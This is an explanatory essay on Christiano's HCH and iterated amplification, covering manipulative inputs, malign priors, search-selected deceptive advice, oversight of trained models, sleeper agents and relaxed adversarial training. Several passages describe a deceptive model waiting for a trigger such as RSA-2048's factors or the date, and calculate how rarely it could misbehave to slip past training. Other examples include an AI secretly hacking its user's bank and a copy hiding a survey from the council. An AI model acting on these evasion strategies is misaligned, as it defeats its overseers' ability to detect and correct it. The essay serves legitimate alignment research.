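Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ questions. He did not know where between those figures attacks would begin to appear.

William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, calculates how long inputs could be if each person could receive only these numbers of different inputs. A set of 10⁸ covers about ten words of typical English, or six pixels of a simple greyscale image. A set of 10³⁰ covers about 38 words, or 24 pixels. The council's question about its bridge has eleven words, and the message "The dam upstream is unsafe. The council must hear this at once" has twelve, so both are slightly over the lower limit. A limit on length would keep out the frightening proof but might not keep out an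 ordinary false alarm.

Saunders calls a person who works under such a limit a low-bandwidth overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, and may read as much as he can in that time. A lookup table listing the low-bandwidth overseer's response to every permitted input could in principle replace him. So anyone who doubts that a great many copies of such a table could do a task should also doubt that a great many restricted humans could.

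A small set of inputs is also easier to test. Christiano estimates that a person writing one question every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would produce two million. He suspects that people trying to find attacks would succeed between ten and a thousand times as often as people picking questions at random. A year's work by ten people would then find as many attacks as 20 million to two billion random questions. That range includes 10⁸, but a search on the scale of 10³⁰ would be infeasible.

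He would be surprised if such a search found an attack on a careful overseer, and thinks the overseer could probably be trained to resist any attack it did find. But testers can find an attack only if they notice its effects, and a person whose aims had changed might keep giving ordinary answers until he received an important question.

### A manipulative letter in pieces

The argument for security amplification leaves a practical problem, because whoever splits the dangerous question would normally read it first. Meta-execution is meant to avoid this by representing everything as messages, each made of a little text and some pointers, which are labels that stand for other messages. A person sees the text and the labels, but not the messages the labels stand for. He may open a label, pass it to another copy with a question, or send back a reply that contains labels of its own. Each step uses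 up part of his budget.

Suppose the council attaches a letter to its question about the bridge, and the letter contains this paragraph:

> The dam above the town will fail this winter. I inspected it myself. Anyone who holds back this warning will be to blame when children drown. Drop your question, pass on this letter word for word, and tell the next reader to do the same.

The man at the top sees only "What should the town do about its bridge, given [letter]?" He asks another copy what each sentence of [letter] contributes, and that copy passes the sentences on without opening them:

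| What one copy sees | What he sends back |
|---|---|
| "The dam above the town will fail this winter." | This claims that [a structure] will fail by [a date]. |
| "I inspected it myself." | The writer says that he has seen [something]. |
| "Anyone who holds back this warning will have drowned children on his conscience." | This is an appeal to guilt. It contains no evidence. |
| "Drop your question, pass on this letter word for word, and tell the next reader to do the same." | This tells the reader what to do. It contains no evidence. |
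| "If a writer says that he has seen [a structure], does that show it will fail by [a date]?" | No. Ask for his measurements. |

The man at the top opens the labels in the claim, because he needs to know what might fail. He then tells the council that a letter predicts the dam will fail this winter, that it gives no evidence except the writer's word, and that the dam's owner should have a recent inspection report.

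The paragraph relies on one reader feeling fear, then guilt, then an urge to act. Here, the copy who reads the order to pass on the letter doesn't know what the letter is about, and the man who knows about the dam never reads the order. A real danger would still come to the council's attention, which is an advantage over ignoring every answer that strays from the question.

A single sentence, or even a phrase, might be enough to corrupt a reader. Christiano considers a person who fails whenever he sees or thinks of the words "not playing solitaire". The copies could split a sentence into single words, with each copy answering questions about his own word. The group could then understand the sentence without anyone seeing the phrase. They could also vary their wording at random. An attacker would then have to make the copies produce the phrase themselves, which should be much harder than writing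 it in a letter.

Arguments are a more serious problem, because somebody has to judge them. The copies can check an argument one step at a time, asking whether [conclusion] follows from [premise 1] and [premise 2]. If a bad argument still persuades them, they may have misjudged a step, which they could split further, or they may have been wrong to find the sequence convincing. Christiano worried about an argument that convinces a reader and still convinces him when he looks at an outline of his own reasoning, and at every further level of abstraction, so that no amount of splitting would stop it. He found it hard to think of a plausible example, and was not sure that an argument that survived so much scrutiny would be unreasonable.

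Other attacks, perhaps including the frightening proof, might exploit an intuition that a person can't explain or break down. The group could put many variants of the question to different copies and treat each reaction as one piece of evidence. This would expose an answer that depended on how the question was worded, but it would not help if the intuition itself was wrong. Christiano later added a note to his account of security amplification saying the basic approach still seemed plausible but meta-execution could not work on its own.

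### What a restricted human no longer knows

People have some knowledge that they can use only on large inputs. Christiano gives an example, which he credits to Wei Dai, of a translator who learned French from many sentences and their translations. She may need to read a whole sentence to use what she learned. If each copy of her sees only one word, the translation will be worse, and after enough splitting the group may not know French at all and may only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary.

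Christiano accepts this loss, but hopes that the restricted group can still become arbitrarily capable by learning from outside sources, including human translators. He also had slight evidence that people can recover more than expected from small pieces. Saunders's post quotes Christiano's account of a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One debater might say that it shows a cat because the ears are pointed, then support this with claims about lines and angles. If they still disagree, the judge may look at a single pixel. Christiano had played three rounds and believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. But the debaters could presumably see the whole picture, which nobody in a tree of restricted humans can do.

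In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai argues that knowing how to be helpful may be like knowing French. Helping someone requires working out what the request means, what the other person would object to and when to ask, and people do most of this without being able to explain how. Sentences are often ambiguous in ways that only a fluent reader notices, so a restricted overseer would take requests too literally without realising it. The overseer could try to learn about helpfulness from people outside the tree, but he would again have to choose how much to show them. Large inputs might corrupt the people he was learning from, while with small inputs he would miss much of what they knew.

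Wei Dai gave the example of an AI system that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into its user's bank because it doesn't know he would object. Christiano replied that this was a failure of competence. He would call the system incorrigible if it hid the hacking because it knew the user would stop it. In his view, a restricted overseer only needs to understand enough to avoid working against the user, and can learn the rest as the user corrects its mistakes. Wei Dai then accepted that the original post had misread what Christiano meant by corrigibility. Christiano's reply narrows the disagreement, but a user can correct a theft only if he finds out about it, and a system that doesn't know he would object has no particular reason to tell him.

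Wei Dai also asked why anyone would use people this way. If each person sees only a few words and can't draw on his ordinary understanding, he works as a "human transistor", and programmers might as well write the algorithm themselves. Christiano answered that even on small inputs people can express far more than hand-written code, and that iterated amplification might produce a fast approximation to an algorithm that is far too slow to run. Saunders draws a similar conclusion about the low-bandwidth version. He sees it as more like humans working out explicitly how to reason, and an AI system learning the result, than like an AI system learning to reason from humans. He became more nervous about the whole approach after learning that Christiano favoured this version.

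### Trusting a less informed viewpoint

The restriction also makes it harder to say what universality would mean. An observer can call a tree universal only if the tree knows everything she knows. A tree of restricted humans fails this test for almost anyone who can read a full page, even if the restriction has done no real damage. *Towards formalizing universality* therefore suggests judging the tree from the impoverished viewpoint of someone with only the knowledge that survives the restriction. Someone must then decide whether that viewpoint is good enough to rely on, and Christiano admitted that this risks begging the question. He thought it was probably all right, but "definitely subtle".

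Wei Dai disagreed in the comments. To him, it seemed sensible by default not to trust a viewpoint less informed than one's own, and Christiano had given no reason to make an exception. Christiano agreed that if the less informed viewpoint expects a computation not to trick the tree, either the trick will fail, or it will work and the viewpoint is too weak to tell. As an example, he imagined convincing someone that she would expect a certain AI system to have good results if she didn't know much chemistry. He thought she should be pretty happy to hear this. The system might still cause a chemical disaster that any chemist could have predicted, but overall she should not expect a safety problem.

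The example is reassuring because chemistry is a single subject with no special connection to whether an AI system is trustworthy. She can also ask a chemist to look at the plans. A restricted human lacks something more relevant, the ability to take in a long message as a whole and notice what its author is trying to do. A closer comparison would be telling her that she would expect a certain salesman to be honest if she had never learned to recognise a confidence trick, which would not reassure her much.

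Christiano did not defend the idea very strongly. He thought the statement had to be so roundabout because the definition was deficient. He saw some appeal in the poorer viewpoint for anyone trying to prove a system safe, because nobody could put everything they know into a proof. But he said that a system universal only from that viewpoint "may or may not be OK", and that he wasn't really worrying about it because he expected the definition to change first.

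### When every member is sheltered

Even if restriction worked perfectly for each person, the team could still misbehave in odd cases, for instance because memetic selection would still occur. Christiano thinks reliability and security amplification would probably solve that problem if designers applied them to groups as well as individuals. He also says that the tools to analyse it are missing and that he finds the subject complicated and confusing.

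A group can also set up harmful optimisation by accident. *Universality and security amplification* gives the example of two innocent-looking subquestions, "What does the user want?" and "What behavior is best according to those values?" In the bridge tree, the first answer might be that the user wants the crossing open before winter. The copy who gets the second question might then recommend hiding a survey that would make the council delay. He has answered his question correctly, but nobody asked him to leave the council in control.

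Christiano later suggested a different second question: given my best guess about what the user wants, what should I do? Someone who answers this has to allow for the guess being wrong, which is a reason to let the council see the survey. Christiano also expects a person planning how to reach a goal to notice a step meant to keep a "meddlesome human" from stopping him, and to recognise it as bad. But in meta-execution, that step might appear only as "remove [obstacle 3]". The copy who reads it would have to open the label to learn that the obstacle is the council, and might see no reason to. Hiding content from people protects them from manipulation, but it also makes it easier for them to help with something they would otherwise have refused to do.

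No limit on what each person reads can entirely rule out malicious reasoning. If a restricted tree is universal, enough uses of one fixed table of human responses can produce arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning, some of which could be malicious. Christiano accepted that the people in the tree would therefore need to know which kinds of optimisation are dangerous and avoid starting them, as well as being sensible. He thought a sufficiently paranoid person might manage this already, but he realistically expected it to go well only because he expected researchers to make progress on the theory of corrigibility.

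## Search and trained models, inside the tree or in its place

In the version of HCH described so far, every idea comes from a person or from the messages people pass to one another. A version strong enough to compete with other AI systems would probably also rely on automated searches. It might search for useful advice, or keep whichever models of the world have predicted best. Eventually, designers would replace the whole tree with a trained neural network. Even if the people in the tree take care not to start any dangerous optimisation themselves, they still have to work with whatever these searches produce.

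### Advice that nobody wrote

In plain HCH, a man who wants a plan for the bridge asks a copy of himself, who writes down the first sensible plan he can think of. In max-HCH, he can instead describe how he would score a plan, and an optimiser returns the highest-scoring possible plan. On Arbital, Christiano guessed that max-HCH could probably match the abilities of the learning algorithm that does the optimising. He thought this "much dicier" for versions of HCH built on a predictor or a market. He also thought that a more guarded human makes the system more likely to reflect that human's interests, but less capable.

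The advice construction from *Towards formalizing universality* puts the search into a single step:

A[C](Q) = Answer(Q, a*), where a* = argmaxₐ Info(a, Q).

The copies score each piece of advice, then use the highest-scoring piece, a*, to help answer Q. They only have to recognise good advice, which is usually much easier than thinking of it, so a* might contain a discovery that they would have needed centuries to make. But they don't know where the advice came from, and they see it only because it scored well.

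Suppose Q is how long the council's bridge will stay safe, and three pieces of advice have these (invented) scores:

| Advice | Real value | Info score |
|---|---|---|
| Find out when the bridge opened. | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Check the north bearings for salt corrosion. | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A detailed description of a hidden crack that does not exist | −0.5 | 0.9 |

The search returns the description of the crack, although nobody wrote it to deceive the council. Unlike useful advice, an invented crack doesn't have to fit the facts about the bridge, only what the copies find believable.

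Such mistakes can decide the result even if they are extremely rare. There are about 10³⁰ possible pieces of advice 100 bits long. If Info badly overrates only one in 10²⁰ of them, it overrates more than ten billion, and the search will choose one of these whenever it outscores the best honest advice. The search therefore acts like the skilled recruiter who picks someone's books for him, except that it selects only for a high score.

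Universality does not rule this out, as Shah noted in the Alignment Newsletter, so protection has to come from the filter and the limits on what people read. The limits must be much stricter than in a tree without search. If one permitted input in a billion would corrupt a copy, the copy might never meet it by chance, but an optimiser would find it if it earned a high score, so every permitted input would have to be safe. Testers could in principle try every input in the smallest set Saunders considered, about 10⁸ messages of roughly ten words. This would take 500 people one year at the pace Christiano assumed for people writing test questions. Testing 10³⁰ inputs would be infeasible.

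Advice longer than ten words would also have to reach the copies in pieces, so the optimiser could look for pieces that are harmless separately but lead the group to a wrong conclusion. The filter would have to catch these, and in the bridge example it has a good chance, because a critic can point out that no photograph or scan shows the crack. But the filter finds its criticisms by a similar search and relies on the same people to score them. If those people share a blind spot that makes the false advice attractive, they may also give the correct criticism a low score.

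In a comment on his post about universality, Christiano said he was aiming for HCH with advice and a budget of kn to dominate HCH with no advice and a budget of n. An advised tree could then oversee a plain one. But the advised tree contains a powerful search that the plain tree does not, and it would need its own overseer.

### Models that predict well for the wrong reason

Christiano's post "Universality and model-based RL", which Shah summarises in the same newsletter, gives HCH a different role. In model-based reinforcement learning, an AI system learns a model of how the world responds to its actions, then uses it to plan. HCH, or a system trained by iterated amplification, would supply a range of possible models and utility functions, which measure how good each outcome is. A standard planning algorithm would then choose the actions.

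The new danger comes from choosing models by how well they have predicted so far. A model could predict well because it describes the world accurately. It could also predict well because it contains an agent that works out what the observers will see and reports it correctly, so that they will rely on the model when a false prediction would serve the agent's ends.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers an idealised version of this problem. The Solomonoff prior assigns a probability to any string of symbols by adding up the weights of all the programs that print it, where a program of length l bits has a weight proportional to 2⁻ˡ. Someone who has seen 0101 can predict the next symbol by comparing the probabilities of 01010 and 01011. Short programs count for most, and the worry is that some of them simulate whole worlds in which intelligent beings could evolve. If those beings realised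 that someone elsewhere was using simple programs to make predictions, they could try to influence that person through the output of the program that simulates their world.

The mathematics shows why a good record can't expose them. Observers update their odds by multiplying:

new odds = old odds × (probability the malicious model gave the data ÷ probability the honest model gave it).

If both models gave every past observation the same probability, the fraction is 1 and the odds never change. A malicious program ten bits shorter than the honest one starts with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much weight, and it keeps that advantage even after a million accurate predictions.

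The malicious program can cheat only a limited number of times. Suppose these two programs are the only ones, and the malicious one assigns zero probability to an event that is about to happen. The observers combine both predictions and give the event a probability of 1/1,025. When it happens, the malicious program loses all its weight and the observers follow the honest one from then on, so the malicious program can make only one false prediction of this sort. This is a strong guarantee of average accuracy over a long period, but it does little for a town if the one false prediction is that its bridge will survive the winter.

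It is unclear how seriously to take the argument about simulated beings. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* gives it some credence because the Solomonoff prior does not account for the fact that any real predictor runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. This omission looks exploitable, though the essay expresses many reservations about whether the attack would work. The danger also depends on the kind of model. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* reports Christiano's point that neural networks without weight sharing are probably safe from it. A short program can run the same few lines a million times, but such a network needs separate parameters for each step of a computation. An agent that thinks for a long time would therefore need an enormous network, and a simpler honest model would usually beat it.

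### Two remedies for malicious models

Christiano's post gives two ways to use universality against malicious models. HCH could inspect the candidates and throw out the malicious ones. A malicious model contains knowledge of its own goals, so a universal HCH knows those goals too and can recognise the model as malicious.

HCH would still have to decide which goals matter. An accurate model of the town has to include a councillor who lies to his colleagues, and HCH should not reject the model for describing his schemes. In a malicious model, an agent's schemes determine the predictions. Telling the two kinds of model apart might require tracing a prediction back through an immense computation, and HCH would then face the same risk as the filter, that something it reads will change the reader's mind.

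The alternative is to make malicious models uncompetitive by asking HCH for a better prior (the starting probabilities assigned to the models). An agent inside a model has to predict the answers using its own views about which worlds are likely, so it has a prior too. A universal HCH must know whatever makes that prior good, so it can put the same knowledge into an honest model without the agent.

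A small advantage in accuracy would be enough to greatly reduce a malicious model's influence. If HCH's models gave each event that happened a probability of 0.80 and the malicious model gave it 0.78, the malicious model's relative weight would fall by a factor of about 300,000 over 500 events. Shah's summary concludes that malicious models will predict worse than HCH as a whole and so will hardly affect the result. But universality only guarantees that HCH's beliefs are no worse than the malicious model's. A malicious model that matched HCH exactly would keep its initial weight, so HCH's prior must also give it very little weight.

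Even a model with a tiny weight could change a planner's decision. For example, a malicious model with a weight of one in a million might predict ten billion units of benefit if the council hands over control of its water supply. When the planner averages over all the models, this prediction adds 10,000 units to the plan's expected value, which could outweigh every honest objection. If no outcome could count for more than 1,000 units, the prediction would add at most a thousandth of a unit. The better prior therefore works best alongside a limit on utility.

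Both remedies assume that HCH can work out what a model knows, and the planner needs this even when no model is malicious. If an honest model is a detailed physical simulation of the town, it contains positions and forces but no label for "people" or "happiness". The utility function has to find the people in the simulation and judge how they are doing. Universality is necessary for this, since any relevant fact the model knows must be available to the utility function. Shah was less sure that it would be sufficient. It might be if the simulation counts as "knowing" whether the people in it are happy, but the definition does not yet settle this.

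### A trained model that waits for a signal

Distillation adds another search, because training adjusts a network until its answers match those of the amplified team. The designers choose what counts as a match but not how the network achieves it. Many networks could give the same answers to every training question but different answers to later ones.

Christiano asks for a guarantee that the trained model will never behave unacceptably. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts his two conditions for defining "acceptable". People should be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward, and requiring acceptable behaviour should not make a hard task much harder. Under this standard, a model can make honest mistakes or do nothing of interest. For example, the council's assistant can be wrong about the bridge, but it must not try to deceive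 the council.

Adversarial training is the usual way to look for rare bad behaviour. A second system, the adversary, searches for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and training penalises the model for each one. A model could escape detection by following the RSA-2048 policy, which is to behave well until its input contains the two prime factors of the number RSA-2048. The model can check a proposed pair almost instantly by multiplying them, but to trigger the bad behaviour the adversary would have to find the factors itself, which is far beyond its abilities.

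Universality alone might not reveal this rule. Even if the overseer found it and understood it perfectly, the adversary still couldn't produce an input that made the model misbehave, so ordinary adversarial training would have nothing to penalise and couldn't correct the model.

Factoring is just one example of a condition that is easier to recognise than to bring about. *Relaxed adversarial training* also mentions the date, which a model trained on large amounts of web text could use to judge whether training was over. Some conditions are worse still, because nobody can prove that any input meets them. For example, a model might wait for a text whose SHA-512 hash, a sort of digital fingerprint, is all zeros. Cryptographers strongly suspect that such a text exists.

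### Describing an input instead of producing it

Christiano's remedy lets the adversary describe a situation without constructing it. An example of such a description, called a pseudo-input, is "the model sees the factors of RSA-2048." The overseer then has to judge what the model would do in that situation, presumably by examining its internal workings, since no one has the actual input to run it on.

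Pseudo-inputs have to meet two conditions. The adversary must be able to easily find a bad one if any exist, and a good model must be able to behave acceptably on all of them without too much difficulty. The second condition rules out descriptions such as "the world in which the model kills all humans". No model could behave acceptably in that world, so the adversary would always win and the penalty would provide no useful training signal.

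*Relaxed adversarial training* replaces this ban with a calculation. For each description α, the overseer estimates

P(α comes true after training) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given α),

and the adversary looks for the description with the largest product. If the overseer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the model will one day see the factors, and a 99 per cent chance that it would then cause harm, the product is about 5 per cent and the penalty is large. For the world in which the model kills everyone, the second probability is 1, but for a good model the first is close to zero, so the product is too.

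The method now depends on the overseer's estimates of which situations will arise and how the model would respond to evidence it has never received. There is some reason for hope, because the overseer is an amplified version of the model and should know about any condition the model checks for. The overseer can ignore conditions that the model cannot recognise. The model's rule might still be encoded in a form too tangled for anyone to understand, and determining whether two complicated circuits compute the same thing generally takes a lot of computation.

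Oversight is also difficult because the harmful rule may not exist yet. *Relaxed adversarial training* describes a model that is honest now but would become deceptive if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. Its overseer could read every belief correctly and find no plan to deceive, because the model has not yet done the reasoning that would produce one. The overseer has to predict what the model would conclude in circumstances it has never faced.

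Shah had doubted an earlier version of Christiano's proposal and became considerably more optimistic when he read this one. He had thought that people would need to understand the model themselves, but in the revised proposal the overseer and the adversary use the tools for examining it, and both can become more capable as the model does. He still thought a guarantee would be hard to obtain, because adversarial training has to remove every vulnerability. He hoped that malicious behaviour might form a natural category that is easier to identify than mistakes in general. He expected experiments to provide evidence on this, but noted that a problem like the RSA-2048 policy could remain undetected even with a perfect record.

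### How much ordinary testing can establish

A model that misbehaves at random is easier to deal with. *Relaxed adversarial training* considers a model that behaves acceptably with the same unknown chance at every step, in training and afterwards. Suppose we start out thinking every value of that chance equally likely, and then see n acceptable steps in training. The chance of at least one unacceptable step in the next m is

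m / (n + m + 1).

After a million good steps, the chance of a failure is about 1 per cent in the next ten thousand steps and 50 per cent in the next million. Testing can therefore be reassuring if it lasts much longer than the model's working life. The risk of disaster is also lower if it would take several failures to cause one.

A deceptive model could choose how often to misbehave. Suppose it has a million steps in training and a million afterwards, can't tell them apart, gains only by misbehaving after training, and is caught if it misbehaves earlier. Its best policy is to misbehave with a probability of about seven in ten million at each step. It then has a 50% chance of getting through training and, if it does, a 50% chance of misbehaving afterwards, so the plan works a quarter of the time. A model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 gets through training every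 time.

This gives a deceptive model a strong incentive to look for differences between training and use. In principle, designers could defeat such a model by making the two indistinguishable, and the formula would apply again. But this would be very hard to do if the model reads current text or acts in the world, because it could learn the date, notice who was using it, or eventually see a factorisation of RSA-2048 in the news.

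The overseer might also be unreliable if it consists of people working with the model they are checking. *Relaxed adversarial training* suggests using an older version that people already trust. If this overseer finds a problem, it can search backwards through saved versions for the point where the problem began, then restart training from just before it. With a thousand saved versions, halving the range each time would take about ten inspections, provided the problem persisted once it appeared. The older version must be recent enough to understand the newer one, so the approach works only if deception develops more slowly than the designers check for it.

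### When training leaves no beliefs to find

Hubinger raised the lookup table problem in *Nuances with ascription universality*, which treats universality as a form of honesty. Under this definition, a system's stated beliefs should contain as much information as any other reasonable interpretation of the system. Christiano thought this version was probably better in the long run, though harder to use in his own arguments. A lookup table of treacherous responses could pass this test, because it contains no search that its stated beliefs could omit.

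Hubinger thinks distillation could have an effect similar to that of an enormous lookup table, though no one expects to build such a table by accident. For example, a turned copy in the amplified team might spend weeks working out which phrases make councillors stop asking questions, then use them in thousands of answers. The next model trains on those answers and may learn to use the phrases on similar questions without learning what they are for. An overseer who asked why the model wrote a particular sentence could correctly conclude that it was imitating a pattern, even though the turned copy had designed that pattern to mislead people.

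The overseer therefore has to know what the amplified team worked out as well as what the trained model knows. Hubinger warns that even if researchers could make every part of a finished model transparent, a practical guarantee could fail unless they could also make the process that produced the model transparent.

Overseeing the team that produced the training answers could take vastly more resources than overseeing the trained model. Suppose the model uses one unit of work per answer, and the team spent 1,000 units on each of a million training answers. An overseer that needs ten times the resources of whatever it oversees would need ten units to cover one of the model's answers, but ten billion to cover the team's work. This is more manageable if the overseer checks the team as it works and the model then answers billions of questions, and much less so if the designers discover a problem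 later and have to examine the whole history at once.

Researchers also disagree about whether the training process must contain the relevant knowledge. In one online exchange, a commenter argued that if a search finds a malicious model, that model is part of the search's state, so any knowledge in the model is also in the process. Hubinger rejected the idea that such a search must on some level understand that the model is malicious. The trained weights might contain only a general ability to think of good strategies for some goal and carry them out. The model would then not work out that deception was useful until it ran, whereas in the lookup-table case the malicious thinking happens before the model is finished. An overseer that covers the whole training process should catch the lookup table, but it could still need pseudo-inputs to predict where the other model's reasoning would lead.

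Researchers have begun to study misaligned models by building them on purpose. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), a podcast interview, Hubinger discusses two such projects at the AI company Anthropic, "Sleeper Agents" and "Sycophancy to Subterfuge". The projects aim to learn how misalignment arises and whether further training can remove it. A sleeper agent behaves normally until something activates it. It resembles the RSA-2048 policy, except that researchers can supply the trigger and so check whether a remedy has worked. However, a model trained to hide a trigger may differ from one that hides because of its own reasoning, and the interview covers whether sleeper agents are a proper model of that sort of deception. If they are not, a remedy that removes the planted behaviour could still fail on a model that reached deception through its own reasoning.

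## Whether HCH could be universal

The filter, the better prior and the search for hidden triggers all assume that HCH can learn whatever the computation it is checking knows. If it cannot, a malicious answer may pass the filter because nobody in HCH understood it. Christiano has not proved that HCH is universal. In what he calls an extremely informal appendix to *Towards formalizing universality*, he goes through four kinds of computation and sketches how HCH might learn what each one knows.

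Three of them start like the picture-labelling example, with a search for a program f that correctly answers a set of old questions and can then answer new ones. The program might work by deduction, by simulation, or by a method no person has ever used. In the fourth kind, a program designs another program.

### Deduction and simulation

Suppose f predicts whether a poker player called Bob is bluffing. It starts from the rules of poker and the axiom that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying, and it reaches each prediction in a few steps. If HCH can see the old hands that the search used, it can catch up with f as follows:

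1. The copies follow f's deductions on the old hands and find that the axioms would have predicted the results.
2. By Bayes' rule, this success makes the axioms more likely to be true.
3. The copies apply the axioms to the new hand and reach every conclusion that f reaches, including the ones it never reports.

The second step can be powerful even with few hands. Suppose the axioms gave a probability of 0.9 to the outcome of each of twenty hands, and guessing gave 0.5. The odds in favour of the axioms would rise by a factor of 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000. Axioms that began at a thousand to one against would end at about 127 to one in favour.

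Simulation is harder. Christiano imagines that f answers questions about a room containing two people, Alice and Bob, by simulating every atom in the room. HCH can confirm that the physics is accurate the same way it confirmed the axioms. But the atoms are unlabeled, as in the simulated town, so HCH still has to work out what information the simulation contains about Alice and Bob.

Christiano proposes searching for bridging hypotheses, which are rules that connect low-level facts to high-level ones, such as "when the atoms in this region move in this pattern, Alice is speaking." HCH can test a rule by checking whether, when applied to the simulation, it explains things people already know about the room, such as who left first. HCH can also check whether the rule fits what people know about Alice in general, since a rule that puts her in two chairs at once is probably wrong. Christiano hopes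 that finding a good rule is not much harder than finding f was, because f already turns atoms into answers about the room and so must contain part of the connection.

However, the old questions may not be enough to pick out the right rule. If many of them are about what Alice said and none are about how she felt, a rule for "Alice is happy" and a rule for "Alice will say that she is happy" could fit them equally well. The two rules give different answers only when she hides her feelings, which is when HCH's choice between them matters most.

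### Reasoning that no person would use

Christiano's third example is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers. A version about the council's bridge needs only three facts:

- **Fact 0:** The bridge will close this winter.
- **Fact 1:** The north bearing has failed.
- **Fact 2:** The council owns the bridge.

The program has been told that fact 2 is true and that a failed bearing would force the bridge to close. Each entry in its table stands for the chance that the fact in that row and the fact in that column are both true:

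| | Fact 0 | Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fact 0** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Fact 1** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Fact 2** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The information given to the program limits the numbers it can use. Fact 2 is certain, so the chance that facts 0 and 2 are both true must equal the chance that fact 0 is true. Fact 1 guarantees fact 0, so the chance that both are true must equal the chance that fact 1 is true. A further condition rules out some tables that no real set of chances could produce. Many tables remain, and the program picks the one with the largest determinant, a number calculated from all nine entries. It then outputs the top left entry, which is a two-thirds chance that the bridge will close.

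This choice is somewhat reasonable. The bearing may have failed and closed the bridge, the bridge may close for another reason, or it may stay open. The table with the largest determinant gives each of these a probability of one third, so in this small case, maximizing the determinant spreads probability evenly over the possibilities the known facts allow.

An observer could say the program believes there is a one-third chance that the bearing has failed. But the rows in the program's own table are unlabeled, and a realistic table might have thousands of them. HCH can easily learn that the number in the top left corner has been a good forecast. It would be much harder for HCH to discover that the second row is about a bearing and to decide whether to believe what the row implies.

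HCH might look for a mathematical argument that the method works, but Christiano does not think a universal system can rely on finding one. The argument could be much harder to find than the program, and a version that people could follow might be much longer than the program. He also expects that some good methods work without any clean argument for them. In those cases, HCH would have to search for bridging hypotheses again to infer from the program's success what the rows mean.

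Suppose HCH guesses that the rows stand for the three facts above. It could explain the program's success in two ways:

- **Coincidence:** The table obeys rules that happen to match what people know about bridges. Separately, the number in its top left corner happens to be a good forecast.
- **Truth:** The real situation tends to be one that a table with a large determinant describes, if its rows stand for these facts.

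The second account explains both the rules and the forecasts with a single claim, so it may be simpler overall. If the first took 80 bits to state and the second 50 (both figures are invented), a reasoner who favours short explanations would start with odds of 2³⁰, or about a billion to one, in favour of the second. Christiano hopes that such a reasoner would prefer the second account exactly when people would believe, after careful thought, that the table describes reality.

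He calls this discussion pretty speculative and says he has no formal version of Bayesian reasoning that really applies to the case. The argument also depends mostly on the hope that the simplest account of an alien method will be the one people would accept after careful thought. Bayes' rule doesn't ensure this, and the copies would still have to find that account among an immense number of others.

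### Programs that design other programs

People sometimes trust a program with almost no track record. If someone writes an automated mathematician that accepts only proofs approved by a proof checker, they expect its theorems to be true because of how it works. Similarly, an AI system could use reasoning it learned in training, f, to design a new method, g, and adopt g after little or no testing.

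HCH can't learn about g from its track record, but Christiano thinks it can learn about g more directly. People trust g because they trust f, and f had reasons to expect g to work. If HCH already dominates f, it knows those reasons too. It can then treat g as a new case of the original problem, starting with everything that it and f knew. This should work unless HCH's way of dominating f depended closely on the details of the observer's initial beliefs.

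Christiano was tentatively optimistic about this kind of computation. He was "much more worried" about opaque computations that "just work", which a search finds because they predict well. The table is the clearest example of the danger, because neither its steps nor its contents mean anything to a person. Opacity can also make self-improvement unsafe, because if f is an opaque program that HCH fails to understand, HCH has no reliable way to understand anything f designs.

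### Knowledge that nobody can put into words

Human experts can be opaque too. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu gives the example of Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician who recorded nearly 3,900 results, often without explaining how he reached them. He said his family's goddess showed them to him in visions. Later mathematicians have proved almost all of them correct.

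In one famous case, someone read Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as the numbers to its right. The answer is house 204 on a street of 288, with a sum of 20,706 on each side. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, a number written as a chain of fractions within fractions, that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said that as soon as he heard the problem, he knew the answer was a continued fraction, and then asked himself which one.

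A continued fraction for √2 solves the puzzle. Its successive approximations include 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408. Subtracting one from the top number and halving the result gives the length of the street, and halving the bottom number gives the house. These three fractions give house 6 of 8, house 35 of 49 and house 204 of 288. A tree of copies could find the last answer by trying about 450 street lengths, and it could check the general rule once somebody proposed it, but neither ability would give it Ramanujan's sense of where to look.

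Zhu accepts that step-by-step verbal reasoning is enough to check Ramanujan's results, but he doubts that it could reproduce the intuitions behind them. He understands universality to require reproducing such intuitions if an AI theorem prover reasoned as Ramanujan did. One reply to Zhu's post is that Ramanujan probably didn't think very differently from other brilliant mathematicians, so a system that could imitate today's best mathematicians could imitate him. This reply doesn't help much, because Zhu has the same doubt about every mathematician since Ramanujan.

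A better reply is that HCH could rely on a harmless Ramanujan's intuition without sharing it. The copies can check how often the theorem prover's claims have been true, and trust new claims on that basis. They have more to learn only if the intuition also reflects facts that the record doesn't support.

But a perfect record can't rule out a theorem prover that states true theorems only to win trust. The copies might reasonably think that "its claims are true" is simpler than "its claims are true whenever we can check them", and so give it a higher probability, but they could be wrong.

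HCH may have to analyze how the theorem prover works to find a hidden motive. A commenter on Zhu's post thought HCH could plausibly do this but saw no reason it should be quick. HCH might have to understand a convoluted algorithm and develop new theory to explain why it works. That would defeat Christiano's hope for a check that takes only k times as long as the original computation. If k is 10, a computation of 10,000 hours needs a check of 100,000 hours. If the time needed to understand a computation instead grows with the square of its length, the check takes 100 million hours.

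The commenter also argued that an overseer who understood everything a model did, and corrected it a little at a time, would in effect be programming it by hand, and that other methods of programming would probably be faster. However, the overseer needs only the knowledge that the model contains, which may be very little. Linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data, probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, yet running it is much easier than designing the same line by hand.

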